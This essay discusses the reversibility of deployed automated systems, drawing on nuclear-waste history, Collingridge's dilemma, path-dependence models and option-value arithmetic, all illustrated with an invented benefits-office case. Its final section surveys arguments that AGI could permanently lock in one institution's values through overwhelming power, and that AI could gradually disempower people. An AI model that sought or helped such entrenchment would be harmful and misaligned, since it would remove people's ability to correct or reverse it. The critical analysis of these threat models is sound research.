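# Reversibility of deployed automated systems, and how users and public interest groups affect whether they can be corrected

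## What it means to reverse a deployed system

Public offices and companies use automated systems to calculate benefits, rank job applicants, flag suspected fraud and answer customers. An automated system here means software that makes decisions about people or strongly influences the decisions staff make. It is deployed once it works on real cases rather than test ones. Some deployed systems contain errors, and others do harm even when they work as their designers intended. Reversibility is the ability to stop using a deployed system and undo the unwanted consequences of its use.

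*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Jan Peter Bergen's 2017 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, sets two conditions for a technology to be fully reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and deployment in society, and they must be able to undo the undesirable outcomes it has already caused. Hofbauer (2022) applies nearly the same definition outside nuclear power, to proposals to cool the earth by reflecting sunlight back into space.

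Bergen starts from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's suggestion that society should treat nuclear energy as a social experiment. Simulations and laboratory tests cannot reveal everything about a complex technology, so people keep learning about its risks while they live with it, and they may learn that they ought to stop using it.

### Stopping without undoing

An invented case shows how one of the two conditions can hold without the other. A city that pays benefits to 40,000 households buys software to calculate each monthly payment. The software wrongly counts a disability allowance as income and underpays 3,000 households by 60 euros a month. After a year, a caseworker traces the fault. The head of the benefits office orders staff to switch the software off, and the next morning they go back to calculating payments on a spreadsheet.

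The city was able to switch the calculator off, but a week later most of the damage has not been undone. It can pay the underpaid households the 720 euros each is owed, 2.16 million euros in total. But some families covered the gap with loans and owe interest. One lost its flat, and another tenant lives there now. A further 200 applicants withdrew their claims after seeing an estimate of almost nothing, and the office has no current address for them. The housing department also relied on the calculator's income figures when it refused rent support, and nobody has connected those refusals with the fault.

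In an article on the burial of radioactive waste, Bergen ranks four ways of undoing harm by how close they come to going back in time. Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the surroundings recover on their own. In the benefits office, next month's payments would be correct once the fault was fixed. Reconstruction also removes the source, but people must then rebuild the earlier state, as when staff reopen 3,000 files and pay the arrears. Containment leaves the source in place and shields people from it. For example, the false income figures might stay in the database behind a block that keeps the housing department from reading them. Compensation ranks last, as when the family that lost its flat receives money instead of getting the flat back.

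Bergen wants people to exhaust the better methods before using the worse ones, and distrusts any claim that compensation makes a technology more reversible. An entirely just settlement can leave things as hard to reverse as before. Bergen also warns that other technologies may offer different options from those for radioactive waste, but the ranking applies reasonably well to a benefits office. It applies very well in one respect, which is that the better ways of undoing are available only if someone designed for them. Staff can reopen those 3,000 files only if somebody decided before the launch to keep the inputs behind every payment.

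### Who has to act, and how quickly

To test whether a country could stop burying its waste, Bergen asks whether an authorised body would be reasonably able to switch to an alternative if problems arose. This is harder to answer than it looks. In the invented city, the caseworker who found the fault had no authority to switch the calculator off. The head of the office did, though under a different contract the decision might have been the supplier's. The alternative was a spreadsheet and staff who still knew how to use it. Such a fallback (the people, skills, procedures or software that can take over) is easy to lose. If the city had dismissed those staff to pay for the calculator, the same faulty program would have been much harder to stop.

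This is why Bergen treats reversibility as a matter of what people can do rather than a property of the machine. The same reactor or software can be fairly reversible in one place and hardly reversible in another. Its reversibility can also change over the years as institutions grow up around it, sometimes to the point of lock-in, where switching to an alternative is very costly.

Timing also matters. Bergen points out that the chance to reverse something may be gone before there is a reason to. For example, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has proposed that operators should be able to retrieve buried nuclear waste for perhaps a hundred years. Retrieval gets harder over that time as workers seal the packages in place and backfill the tunnels, and it stops being realistic once they close the repository. Yet some of the agency's reasons for wanting retrieval, such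 as better treatment methods or worse performance than expected, may become pressing only long after the repository closes. The 200 applicants who moved away are a smaller example of the same problem.

Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and more is not always better, because a technology needs some stability to work at all. Being able to undo a technology's effects can also conflict with being able to stop using it, which Bergen calls the reversibility paradox. The example is partitioning and transmutation, a process still in development that could in theory cut the hazardous life of high-level waste to between 500 and 1,000 years. It would undo much more of the harm than burial does, but it would require large and expensive plants that a country might then find very hard to give up. Something similar could happen with software if a city built an elaborate archive so that it could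 correct any past decision. Other departments might come to depend on the archive, leaving the city unable to switch off the system that feeds it.

### Repair and withdrawal

People who find a fault in a system can correct it by repairing it, which means changing it while it stays in use, or by withdrawing it, which means ending its use or development because of harm or failure. Bergen's history of nuclear power has a rough parallel for each. In the 1960s and 1970s, the French electricity company EDF replaced the gas-graphite reactor design of the country's atomic energy commission with pressurised-water reactors. The nuclear programme continued, and Bergen calls the change a partial reversal, though a new reactor type is a far bigger change than a software patch. In the United States, stricter safety rules raised costs while opponents gained new grounds for going to court, and by the end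 of the 1970s the expansion of nuclear power had stopped, although existing plants kept running.

Whether people consider withdrawing a system or only repairing it also shows how far they are willing to question the choice to use it. The Nuclear Energy Agency uses "reversibility" to mean the ability to revisit decisions made while building a nuclear waste repository. Bergen objects that this excludes the decision to bury the waste at all. An office can likewise adjust a software system's thresholds and reword its letters for years without asking whether it should be using the system.

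Repairing or withdrawing a system does not correct the decisions it has already made, so someone has to deal with those separately. If the supplier corrects the rule on disability allowances in month twelve, every later payment will be right, but the 2.16 million euros will still be missing. Switching the calculator off would not change past payments either.

### Collingridge's dilemma

It would be better to find such faults before anyone depends on the system. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the technology policy writer David Collingridge explained why this so often fails, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. While a technology is young, they can change it but do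 not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 makers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the effects are visible, but changing the car means changing the many other technologies that have come to depend on it.

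Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He held that people decide about new technologies in ignorance, unable even to list the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them. His remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision has this quality when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can remove quickly and at little expense. He regarded two other pieces of advice as equivalent: choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. (Economists give the benefit of an open choice a name, option value.)

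According to Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge preferred many small units to a few very large ones, and low fixed costs where nobody can predict the cost of a remedy. He was wary of projects that had long lead times or needed specialised infrastructure. He also distinguished between the cost of an error, the cost of applying the remedy, and the time the response takes.

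In the invented city the remedy was cheap and the office applied it overnight. The expensive part was the year in which nobody noticed. The fault affected 7.5 per cent of payments, so if staff had checked 100 random payments by hand each month, the chance that the first month's sample contained at least one wrong payment would have been above 99.9 per cent. Caught then, the shortfall would have been 180,000 euros, a twelfth of the actual sum. (This assumes that the person checking understood the rule on disability allowances better than the programmers did.)

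Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy sees this as the weak point in the case for it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. A developer advised to take the most correctable path can't tell which path that is or how much to spend on it. The advice to keep options open has a similar problem, because every decision closes some options and opens others, and developers would need a forecast to know which ones people will want. Mistakes are certain, but they may not be serious enough to justify the expense of flexibility. Croy adds that a less flexible course may be the reasonable one when a problem is urgent.

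These are good objections to a general rule that every technology should be easy to correct, but they apply less to a benefits calculator because, as Croy points out, ignorance comes in degrees. Someone assessing the electric car in 1990 knew far more than someone assessing the car in 1908. A city buying software to apply written benefit rules is closer to the 1990 case. It knows that programmers can misread rules, and before signing the contract it can find out what a monthly sample or a complete set of records would cost. Croy's objection still mostly holds for a system whose uses nobody can yet list. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities among the risks that have proved harder to manage, along with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation. The article recommends assessing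 separately what people know about a risk and how well they can control it. This seems wise for software, because a program can be technically trivial to turn off even when its effects are obscure, and people may not dare to turn off a program even when everyone understands its fault.

Croy proposes, more modestly than Collingridge, that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. For teaching software, Croy favoured programs that advise a teacher over programs that make the decision, because a teacher can adapt to an unexpected case. This preference depended on computers not matching people in judgement and learning, a safer assumption in 1996 than now.

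Collingridge's followers often call a decision or technology "corrigible" if it is easy to correct. In AI alignment research, the word instead describes an AI agent that does not resist when people try to correct it or shut it down.

### Users, subjects and four questions

Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in controlling it. Genus and Stirling note that he did not explain how to identify those people or ensure that they have any influence. Automated decisions involve at least two groups, users and subjects. A user operates a system or chooses to use it. A subject is a person the system makes decisions about, often without having chosen it or knowing that it exists. In the invented city, the caseworkers and the managers who bought the calculator are users, and the claimants are subjects. One person can be both, such as someone who asks a chatbot for advice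 about their own tax.

Caseworkers and claimants see different things. A caseworker may handle hundreds of payments and notice that households with a disabled member keep receiving low ones. A claimant sees one payment but knows that the rent is overdue, which the caseworker may not know. A public interest group is an organisation outside both government and the supplier that acts for affected people, such as a legal aid office, a union or a rights group. It may see such payments from forty different clients.

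Four questions make it possible to compare one attempt at correction with another.

- **Who noticed the fault?** The answer may be a user, a subject, a public interest group, an auditor or the supplier. Noticing is not the same as being believed, so the date of the first complaint matters as well as the date on which the office accepted it.
- **Who had the authority to act?** This might be a manager, a minister, a court or the company that runs the software. The person who notices a fault often cannot stop it.
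- **How long did stopping take?** The invented city took one day from the order and a year from the first wrong payment. Both figures are correct, so an account of a case has to give the starting point.
- **What did anyone manage to undo?** Arrears are the easy part to count. A list of underpaid households would show 3,000 names, and the 200 applicants who gave up would not be on it.

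## How path dependence makes a technology hard to reverse

The invented city could go back to a spreadsheet because it had used its calculator for only a year. After ten years, the staff who understood the spreadsheet might have retired, and other departments might have built systems around the calculator's output. The calculator could then be hard to replace, even though nobody had decided to make it permanent. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices, some of them trivial or accidental, limit what people can practically choose later.

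The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers don't care whether they keep left or right. The more drivers choose one side, the more sense it makes for the next driver to choose it. One side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everyone drives on that side. Once they do, paying a few drivers to change sides would achieve nothing.

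Bergen divides path dependence into three phases. In the first, several options are open and nobody knows how well each will perform. It ends when one option gains a small lead, for reasons that may have little to do with its quality. In the second, each adoption makes further adoptions more likely, and the alternatives look worse by comparison. The third is lock-in, which Bergen stresses is a fairly weak kind of irreversibility, since people could still switch in principle and an outside shock often makes them do so eventually.

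The middle phase depends on what economists call increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur identified four sources:

- **Scale.** A supplier with high set-up costs can spread them over more customers.
- **Learning.** Users find faults and designers fix them. Supersonic aircraft, for instance, improved quickly once they had spent time in the air.
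- **Expectations.** People choose what they think others will choose, which can make the prediction come true.
- **Networks.** *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic history site EH.net, gives the case of railways, which find a track gauge more valuable when more connecting lines use it.

The alternatives can also lose ground because the leading option absorbs the money and attention that someone might have spent on developing them.

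### Arthur's model

Arthur turned this idea into a model that anyone can work through by hand. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) naturally prefer B. To an S buyer, A is worth a + s × n(A) and B is worth b + s × n(B). Here a and b are the values of the two technologies when nobody else uses them, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier adopters, and s is the value that each earlier adopter adds. An S buyer therefore abandons B for A when

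n(A) − n(B) > (b − a) / s

Suppose S buyers prefer B to A by 4 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 units to its value. An S buyer will then choose A once A leads by more than 8 adopters (4 ÷ 0.5). R buyers already prefer A, so from that point everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing.

If R buyers prefer A by the same 4 units, B can win in the same way. The lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin, until one technology is 9 ahead. That takes 81 buyers on average if buyers follow their natural preference when the two options tie. Each technology starts with an even chance, but if the first three buyers all happen to be type R, A's chance of winning rises to two in three. (The online restatement *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* prints the formula for this probability the wrong way round, so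 that an early lead for A would count against it.)

The timing of a remedy also matters in this model, because A's advantage grows with its lead. When A leads by 9, it is worth only half a unit more than B to an S buyer, so a one-unit subsidy on B would win that buyer back. When A leads by 100, the gap is 46 units for an S buyer and 54 for an R buyer. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) concludes that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome.

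Arthur assumed, for simplicity, that buyers cannot wait, that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that the version each buyer gets never changes afterwards. Lock-in also depends on returns continuing to rise. If learning stops and the benefits level off, two technologies can share the market.

Arthur conceded that these races differ from the most common real case, in which people adopt a technology because it suits them and have adapted their habits and equipment to it by the time conditions change. His examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. This case fits the benefits office much better than a contest between A and B does, because a city that has bought one calculator wants to know what it would cost to stop using it, whatever other cities have bought.

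### Commitments that depend on each other

Bergen takes the idea of a micro-irreversibility from the economic historian Paul David, who studied the difficulty of leaving a technology at the level of single decisions. A micro-irreversibility exists whenever people must give up something to undo the effects of a decision about resources, and what they give up may be small or substantial. Micro-irreversibilities are harder to undo when they depend on each other, because then nobody can undo one without undoing the others.

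Some invented figures for the city show the difference this makes. In the tenth year, the office estimates that a better calculator would be worth 160,000 euros to it. The new software costs 60,000 euros and retraining staff another 40,000. The housing department's program reads the old calculator's files, and rewriting it costs 50,000. Leaving the supplier's contract early costs 70,000. Each of these costs is less than the new calculator is worth, but together they come to 220,000 euros, so the city keeps the old one. If it waits until the contract expires, the total falls to 150,000 and switching becomes worthwhile. If a manager renews the contract for another ten years without thinking about it, the city loses the chance to switch at the lower cost.

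Bergen sorts micro-irreversibilities into material, institutional and symbolic ones. In nuclear waste management, test sites and packaged waste are material, regulations and preferred methods of assessing risk are institutional, and shared values and stories about what the technology is for are symbolic. In the benefits office, the data pipelines that carry income records to the housing department would be material. The supplier's contract would be institutional, as would a rule that caseworkers must justify any departure from the calculated figure. A belief that the computer is objective would be symbolic, and such a belief can be hard to give up. The British Post Office, for example, insisted for years that its Horizon accounting system was sound.

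The office can estimate what new pipelines would cost, but it is much harder to estimate what managers would lose by admitting that they had trusted a faulty program for ten years. A finance department's list of switching costs will probably leave this out.

### The case of buried nuclear waste

Bergen's study of geological disposal, the plan to bury high-level radioactive waste deep underground, is a strong test of whether institutional and symbolic commitments can lock in a technology without much physical investment. He uses the history of the United States from 1944 to 1987 to examine whether an authorised body could switch to an alternative. He also asks whether burial exhausts the possibilities for undoing the consequences of the waste.

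In 1944 the weapons programme built its first store for high-level liquid waste at Hanford in Washington State. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress set up in 1946, had to both promote and regulate nuclear technology, and gave waste a low priority. In 1953 President Eisenhower called for a private nuclear industry in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, which also made containing the atom's dangers a national theme. In 1957 a National Research Council committee advised that deep burial could be safe and feasible, and envisaged waste "disposed of without concern for its recovery".

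That report gave the new industry reason to assume that somebody would solve the waste problem later. The commission expected companies to reprocess spent fuel, extracting the uranium and plutonium for reuse, and bury what remained, so for almost two decades it saw little need to study alternatives systematically.

In the 1970s almost every part of this plan ran into trouble. The commission proposed a demonstration repository at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 but dropped it two years later, partly because old oil and gas boreholes ran through the site. It then proposed storing waste at the surface, where operators could retrieve it. Opponents feared that a cheap temporary store would become permanent, and the government abandoned the idea in 1975. Researchers also compared other options, including sending waste into space and burying it under the seabed or Arctic ice. Meanwhile one reprocessing plant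 closed, another never reached full operation, and in 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing because of the risk that plutonium would spread.

These failures strengthened the case for burial. Without reprocessing, the country had to dispose of whole spent fuel, which was bulkier and stayed dangerous for longer than reprocessing waste. This made a solution more urgent, and officials under pressure turned to the method they knew best. In 1978 a federal review group admitted that too little was known about running a repository but still strongly recommended going ahead. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set a target of having repositories working by 1998. Officials chose nine candidate sites and narrowed them to three, and in 1987 Congress restricted the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

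The Obama administration gave up on the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository in 2011, but burial remained the preferred solution. Bergen concludes that abandoning geological disposal within a reasonable time would be difficult, if not impossible, for an American agency. A technology can therefore be locked in before anyone has a working civilian example of it.

Officials may, however, have kept choosing burial because it was the best option. Bergen admits that no one can prove what they would have done if a better one had existed, but he argues that the lack of alternatives is partly a result of the earlier commitment, and that the standards for judging alternatives, especially safety and containment, came out of the same history. His argument makes lock-in plausible, but it doesn't show that any of the neglected alternatives would have worked. The history is stronger evidence of how a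 commitment survives repeated failure than evidence that choosing burial was a mistake.

The answer to Bergen's second question is also no. Burial mostly contains the waste rather than eliminating it, and closing the repository would make it very hard to apply a better treatment later. Bergen therefore calls geological disposal practically irreversible at present.

### Reversible decisions and retrievable waste

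The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes the "reversibility" of a nuclear waste repository, meaning the ability to revisit decisions about it, from "retrievability", the ability to get the waste back out. A government could reverse its decision to use a site and still find it extremely hard to recover packages already sealed inside. Operators could also keep every package within reach without anyone intending to reconsider the plan.

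The benefits office also needs both stored inputs and a set date for reconsidering the calculator. Keeping the inputs behind every payment is like keeping waste retrievable, but it doesn't make managers reconsider the calculator itself. They might do that only if the contract or a law sets a date for it.

Bergen noticed that by making burial more flexible through these provisions, the agency answered some of the criticism of burial and so reduced the pressure to develop alternatives. Something similar could happen if the city set up a good appeals desk for people with wrong payments. The desk would help those people, but it might also make a bad calculator tolerable enough to keep for another decade.

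### Nuclear power in India, France and the United States

Bergen compares nuclear power programmes between 1945 and 1980 to see who could interrupt this kind of commitment. He describes each technology as a set of ideas, institutions and physical equipment. As long as these support one another, people renew the technology by following the usual rules and using the existing equipment. Opponents get a chance to interrupt it when the parts conflict, so that pursuing one weakens another, but they can use that chance only if they have enough information and authority.

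Bergen judges India's nuclear power programme largely irreversible, although nuclear power supplied only about 4 per cent of the country's electricity when he wrote. In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a three-phase plan that led from heavy-water reactors to breeder reactors and finally to reactors running on thorium, which India has in large quantities. Each phase would supply fuel for the next, and the plan matched the new state's wish for independence. One government department ran both civil and military research, and its leaders answered directly to the prime minister. Secrecy kept critics from learning much about accidents.

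The French change of reactor type came from inside the nuclear establishment. The atomic energy commission favoured gas-graphite reactors, which suited its interest in plutonium for weapons. The electricity company EDF argued for judging reactors by the cost of a kilowatt-hour, and it had enough control over power-station design to act on this. EDF won on reactors, but the commission kept control of most of the rest of the fuel cycle. According to Bergen, this partial reversal may have helped the programme succeed, and nuclear power later supplied more than 75 per cent of French electricity. Fixing the part of a system that works worst can therefore make the whole system harder to abandon.

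In the United States, outsiders had more power, including access to the courts. Officials had promised that nuclear energy would be both safe and cheap, but stricter safety rules made it harder to keep both promises. Critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission was regulating the industry it promoted, and in 1974 they succeeded in having it broken up. The programme also relied on private companies, which had helped it grow quickly but stopped ordering plants once they expected to lose money. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 confirmed many people's doubts.

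Bergen drew his two conditions for reversibility from these cases: people must be able to stop a technology and to undo it. For people to be able to stop a technology, he thinks there should be conflicts within it that they can act on, and insiders and outsiders should have roughly equal resources. He added the second condition because the United States had stopped expanding nuclear power but still had the reactors and the waste.

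Three countries are too few to determine how much outside pressure mattered compared with private companies' fear of losses. Bergen also left out Germany and Italy, which did abandon nuclear power, on the grounds that exceptional disasters had triggered their decisions and neither had developed its own technology. But it is hard to explain reversibility by the hardware alone, because France and the United States ended up with similar types of reactor but differed greatly in their ability to stop building them.

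### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that people have greatly exaggerated the harm lock-in does. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly, though nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people end up with a worse option even though a better one was known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a real market failure, and they argue that it requires very special circumstances.

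Liebowitz and Margolis take their main example from Arthur. The first buyer gets 10 units of value from technology A and only 4 from B, and so chooses A, and later buyers follow. But B improves faster, and if all users share the benefits of later adoptions, everyone would be better off with B once there were more than thirty users. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers who knew these figures and expected a large market would choose B from the start. If nobody knew the figures, the mistake was unavoidable. If only a few people knew, they could make money by buying the rights to B and paying the first customers to use it. With 100 expected adopters, the owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 units on these payments and the owner of B up to 2,090, so B should win.

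Their historical example is the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats, which others had used as a standard case of a worse technology winning. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, VHS outsold Betamax within months. Buyers cared more about recording a whole film or football game than about having a smaller cassette. On this account, Betamax's early lead did not lock in the market, because buyers preferred VHS.

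A city that keeps an ageing calculator may be making a sensible decision, because switching has real costs. This is a strong objection to treating every old technology as a case of harmful lock-in. Anyone who claims the city is harmfully locked in should be able to name a better option that it could adopt.

Bergen accepts that economists have often overstated the inefficiency of lock-in, but argues that it can still do harm by entrenching one group's power or making a harmful practice seem normal. Flexibility also has value when people are still learning what a technology does. Liebowitz and Margolis's second-degree path dependence, where nobody could have known better, is roughly the situation Collingridge worried about. A claimant's payments can remain wrong even if nobody made an economic error.

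The objection is also weakest where there is no ordinary market. In their reference article *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of harmful lock-in in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". People who claim benefits cannot go to a rival benefits office. The invented city would have to pay 220,000 euros from its own budget to switch, while the families suffer the losses from the debts and evictions. If those losses came to 100,000 euros, the total benefit of switching would be 260,000 and the city ought to switch, but its own accounts would still show a loss of 60,000. This would be harmful lock-in by Liebowitz and Margolis's definition, which counts benefits to society as a whole.

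Their remedy might still solve part of the problem, since a rival software company could offer the city a discount large enough to cover the cost of switching. But no company would profit in the same way if the city went back to having caseworkers calculate payments, even if that would be the best choice.

### What carries over to software

Bergen expects his advice on avoiding lock-in to apply to other technologies, and much of the mechanism does apply to software. Once a company has written a program, it can copy it for almost nothing, so each new customer helps spread the original cost. Networks of users also contribute to lock-in. *Increasing Returns*, a Santa Fe Institute page on Arthur's work, explains that a technology with such a network can get ahead, gain more users as a result and lock up much of the market.

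Arthur's model assumes that a buyer's version of a technology never changes. This fits software badly, because a supplier can update every customer's program overnight. Such updates make software much easier to repair than a reactor. But they also give customers a reason to wait for the next update instead of leaving, and make them dependent on the one company that can supply it.

A city can switch off its benefits calculator in a minute and cheaply store a copy of the old program, whereas a country cannot keep a spare reactor industry. The difficulty in going back is organisational, because the copy is useful only while someone in the office can still run it and tell whether its answers are right. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to function with highly durable capital assets. In a benefits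 office, these would include the forms, the income categories, and the understanding of which department sends what to whom. They can easily outlast the program that introduced them, and a replacement may have to reproduce them, faults included, before anyone can use it.

Data is easy to copy, which makes errors in it harder to undo in one respect. Nuclear waste stays in a known place if its repository works, but a false income figure can pass from the calculator to the housing department and then to a debt collector, and each may keep its own copy. Switching off the calculator does not delete those copies. To correct the figure everywhere, the city would need a record of who had received it, and would have to start keeping that record before anyone knew the figure was wrong.

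## What reversibility is worth, and whether AI could make errors permanent

Keeping a list of everyone who received a household's income figure costs the city money from the start, and the city may never need the list. Short contracts, stored inputs and staff who can still work out a payment by hand also cost money every year. To decide how much to spend on these measures, the city needs some idea of what the ability to reverse a decision is worth. Economists found a way to calculate this in the 1970s.

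Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied choices that nobody can take back, such as developing a wilderness. Planners cannot know what the wilderness will be worth to people in thirty years, but they will know more later. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that treating the average expected benefit as certain makes the irreversible choice look too good, because it leaves out the chance to decide differently once people know more. That chance has an option value, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

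### A two-period example

Suppose the city is considering a system that would run for two years. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is good and brings benefits of 50 a year (in thousands of euros), and a 30 per cent chance that it is bad and does harm of 100 a year. On average, the system is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 a year, or 10 over the two years if nobody can stop it.

Now suppose the city finds out after the first year which kind of system it has, and can stop a bad one at a cost of 10. The first year is still worth 5 on average. In the second year the city either gets 50 from a good system or pays 10 to be rid of a bad one:

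5 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 37

Reversibility is worth the difference, 27, so the city should be willing to pay up to that amount for it. A planner who used only the averages would miss this value and see no reason ever to stop, because the second year is worth 5 on average.

The value of 27 depends as much on the city finding out that the system is bad as on being able to stop it. Without that information, the city will leave the system running, and the switch is worth nothing. If it has an even chance of noticing a bad system in time, perhaps because a caseworker or claimant complains, the switch is worth 13.5. Reversibility also loses value as stopping becomes more expensive, falling from 27 to 12 at a cost of 60 and to zero at 100. Path dependence reduces the option's value by raising this cost, even when the city is still formally able to stop the system.

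This calculation covers only the value of being able to stop the system. The bad system does 100 of harm by the end of the first year, and the 37 includes that loss. If the city could also undo half of that harm at no cost, the plan would gain another 0.3 × 50 = 15.

### When flexibility is the wrong choice

The simplest way to keep an option open is to wait. If a neighbouring city tries the system first, the invented city can wait a year and adopt the system only if it turns out to be good. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 50 = 35, far more than the 10 the city would get from adopting an unstoppable system at once. But it is slightly less than the 37 from adopting a stoppable system at once, so being able to stop gives the city less reason to wait. If no neighbour tries the system, the city learns nothing by waiting and loses a year worth 5 on average.

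Doing nothing can also cause irreversible losses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) pointed out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that both sides of a decision often carry such losses. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country also can't recover the money it has spent on reducing them. In the benefits office, a family might lose its flat while officials wait for a calculator they can trust. Officials can't decide by following a rule against irreversible harm, because either choice could cause it, so they have to compare how large and how likely the two losses are.

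The economist Larry Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that people who expect to learn more should not always pay more for flexibility. Suppose a program has two possible set-ups. The right one would bring the city 60 and the wrong one would cost it 40, and each is equally likely to be right. The old spreadsheet would bring 20. The city can commit to the program, or pay 5 to keep the spreadsheet available.

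If the city will learn nothing before it picks a set-up, the program is worth 10 on average, so the city should pay the 5 and use the spreadsheet, which leaves it with 15. If it will learn which set-up is right, the program is worth 60 and the spreadsheet isn't worth the 5, so better information makes it safe to commit to the program. This example is unusually simple, but something similar happens whenever people can adjust a system after committing to it, as they often can with software.

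### From costly to permanent

The example covers only two years, which limits the damage. If the system ran for eleven years, being able to stop it after the first year would be worth 0.3 × (1,000 − 10) = 297, and every further year would add 30. If an error lasted forever, it would justify spending almost anything on reversibility, at least for someone who weighs future and present harm equally. The value of reversibility therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make errors permanent, and some arguments that it could are much better than others.

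"Irreversible" usually means something weaker than permanent. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. A later group with more knowledge or money might still reverse it. Such a change has long-lasting effects, and people can undo it only at enormous cost, if at all. It also adds, damages or removes something that has no working substitute. A practically irreversible change can be good. Electricity is one of their examples, because getting rid of it now would probably kill huge numbers of people.

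People who write about the far future use "lock-in" in a stronger sense than economists do. By one definition in *What is lock-in*, an online survey of the term, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Economists' lock-in ends when somebody pays the switching cost, so anyone arguing that it amounts to the stronger kind has to explain why nobody would ever pay it.

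### Lock-in by a dominant institution

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) offers such an explanation. Every past regime has depended on people, who die, change their minds and interpret the founders' wishes differently. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can, could remove these sources of change. A digital record can preserve a detailed description of someone's values exactly, and AI systems that do not age can run an institution that pursues those values. The institution can compare the systems with stored originals and reset any that drift. If it also had enough economic and military power to defeat every challenger, it could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

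The part about records is sound, because error correction is ordinary engineering. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and once a year corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two, the digit is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million in any year, and with five copies the chance of losing the digit is about one in a hundred million.

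But the arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. If every copy of an AI system misreads an instruction in the same way, a vote among them will confirm the mistake. Error correction can therefore preserve a text perfectly while its readers misapply it to a situation its writers never imagined, and the misreading could last as long as the text.

The requirement of overwhelming power matters more, because without it an institution with perfectly stable goals can still lose a war or an election. Finnveden and colleagues argue from computing and physics that lock-in would be technologically feasible, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely. Nobody has data on institutions of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier relied on the idea in a series of essays, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough"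 and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not by an in-depth technical report.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses history to argue for the same conclusion. MacAskill argues that a society's values could easily have turned out differently, and gives the abolition of slavery as an example of a change that was not bound to happen. Values can also last once they become dominant. After centuries of competition between Chinese schools of thought, Confucianism became the official doctrine and stayed influential for about two thousand years. MacAskill argues that AGI could let whoever controls it make their values last much longer, because software can copy itself and can keep running indefinitely.

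The history gives MacAskill's premises some empirical support, but the conclusion that values could become permanent still rests on the same reasoning about AGI. Confucianism changed a great deal over those two thousand years and eventually lost its official position. Values have persisted for a very long time, but in every known case they depended on people who could change them. MacAskill recommends keeping many options open, but notes that this may require locking in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

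Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writing that treats AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. The criticism is fair for any argument that goes straight from a capable machine to an unchallengeable government. Finnveden and colleagues partly avoid it by making such power a condition of their argument, though they leave open how anyone would get it.

### Gradual disempowerment

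*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how AI could make errors permanent without a takeover or a sudden leap in technology. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and artists. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in all these roles, leaders will have less reason to give people what they want. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

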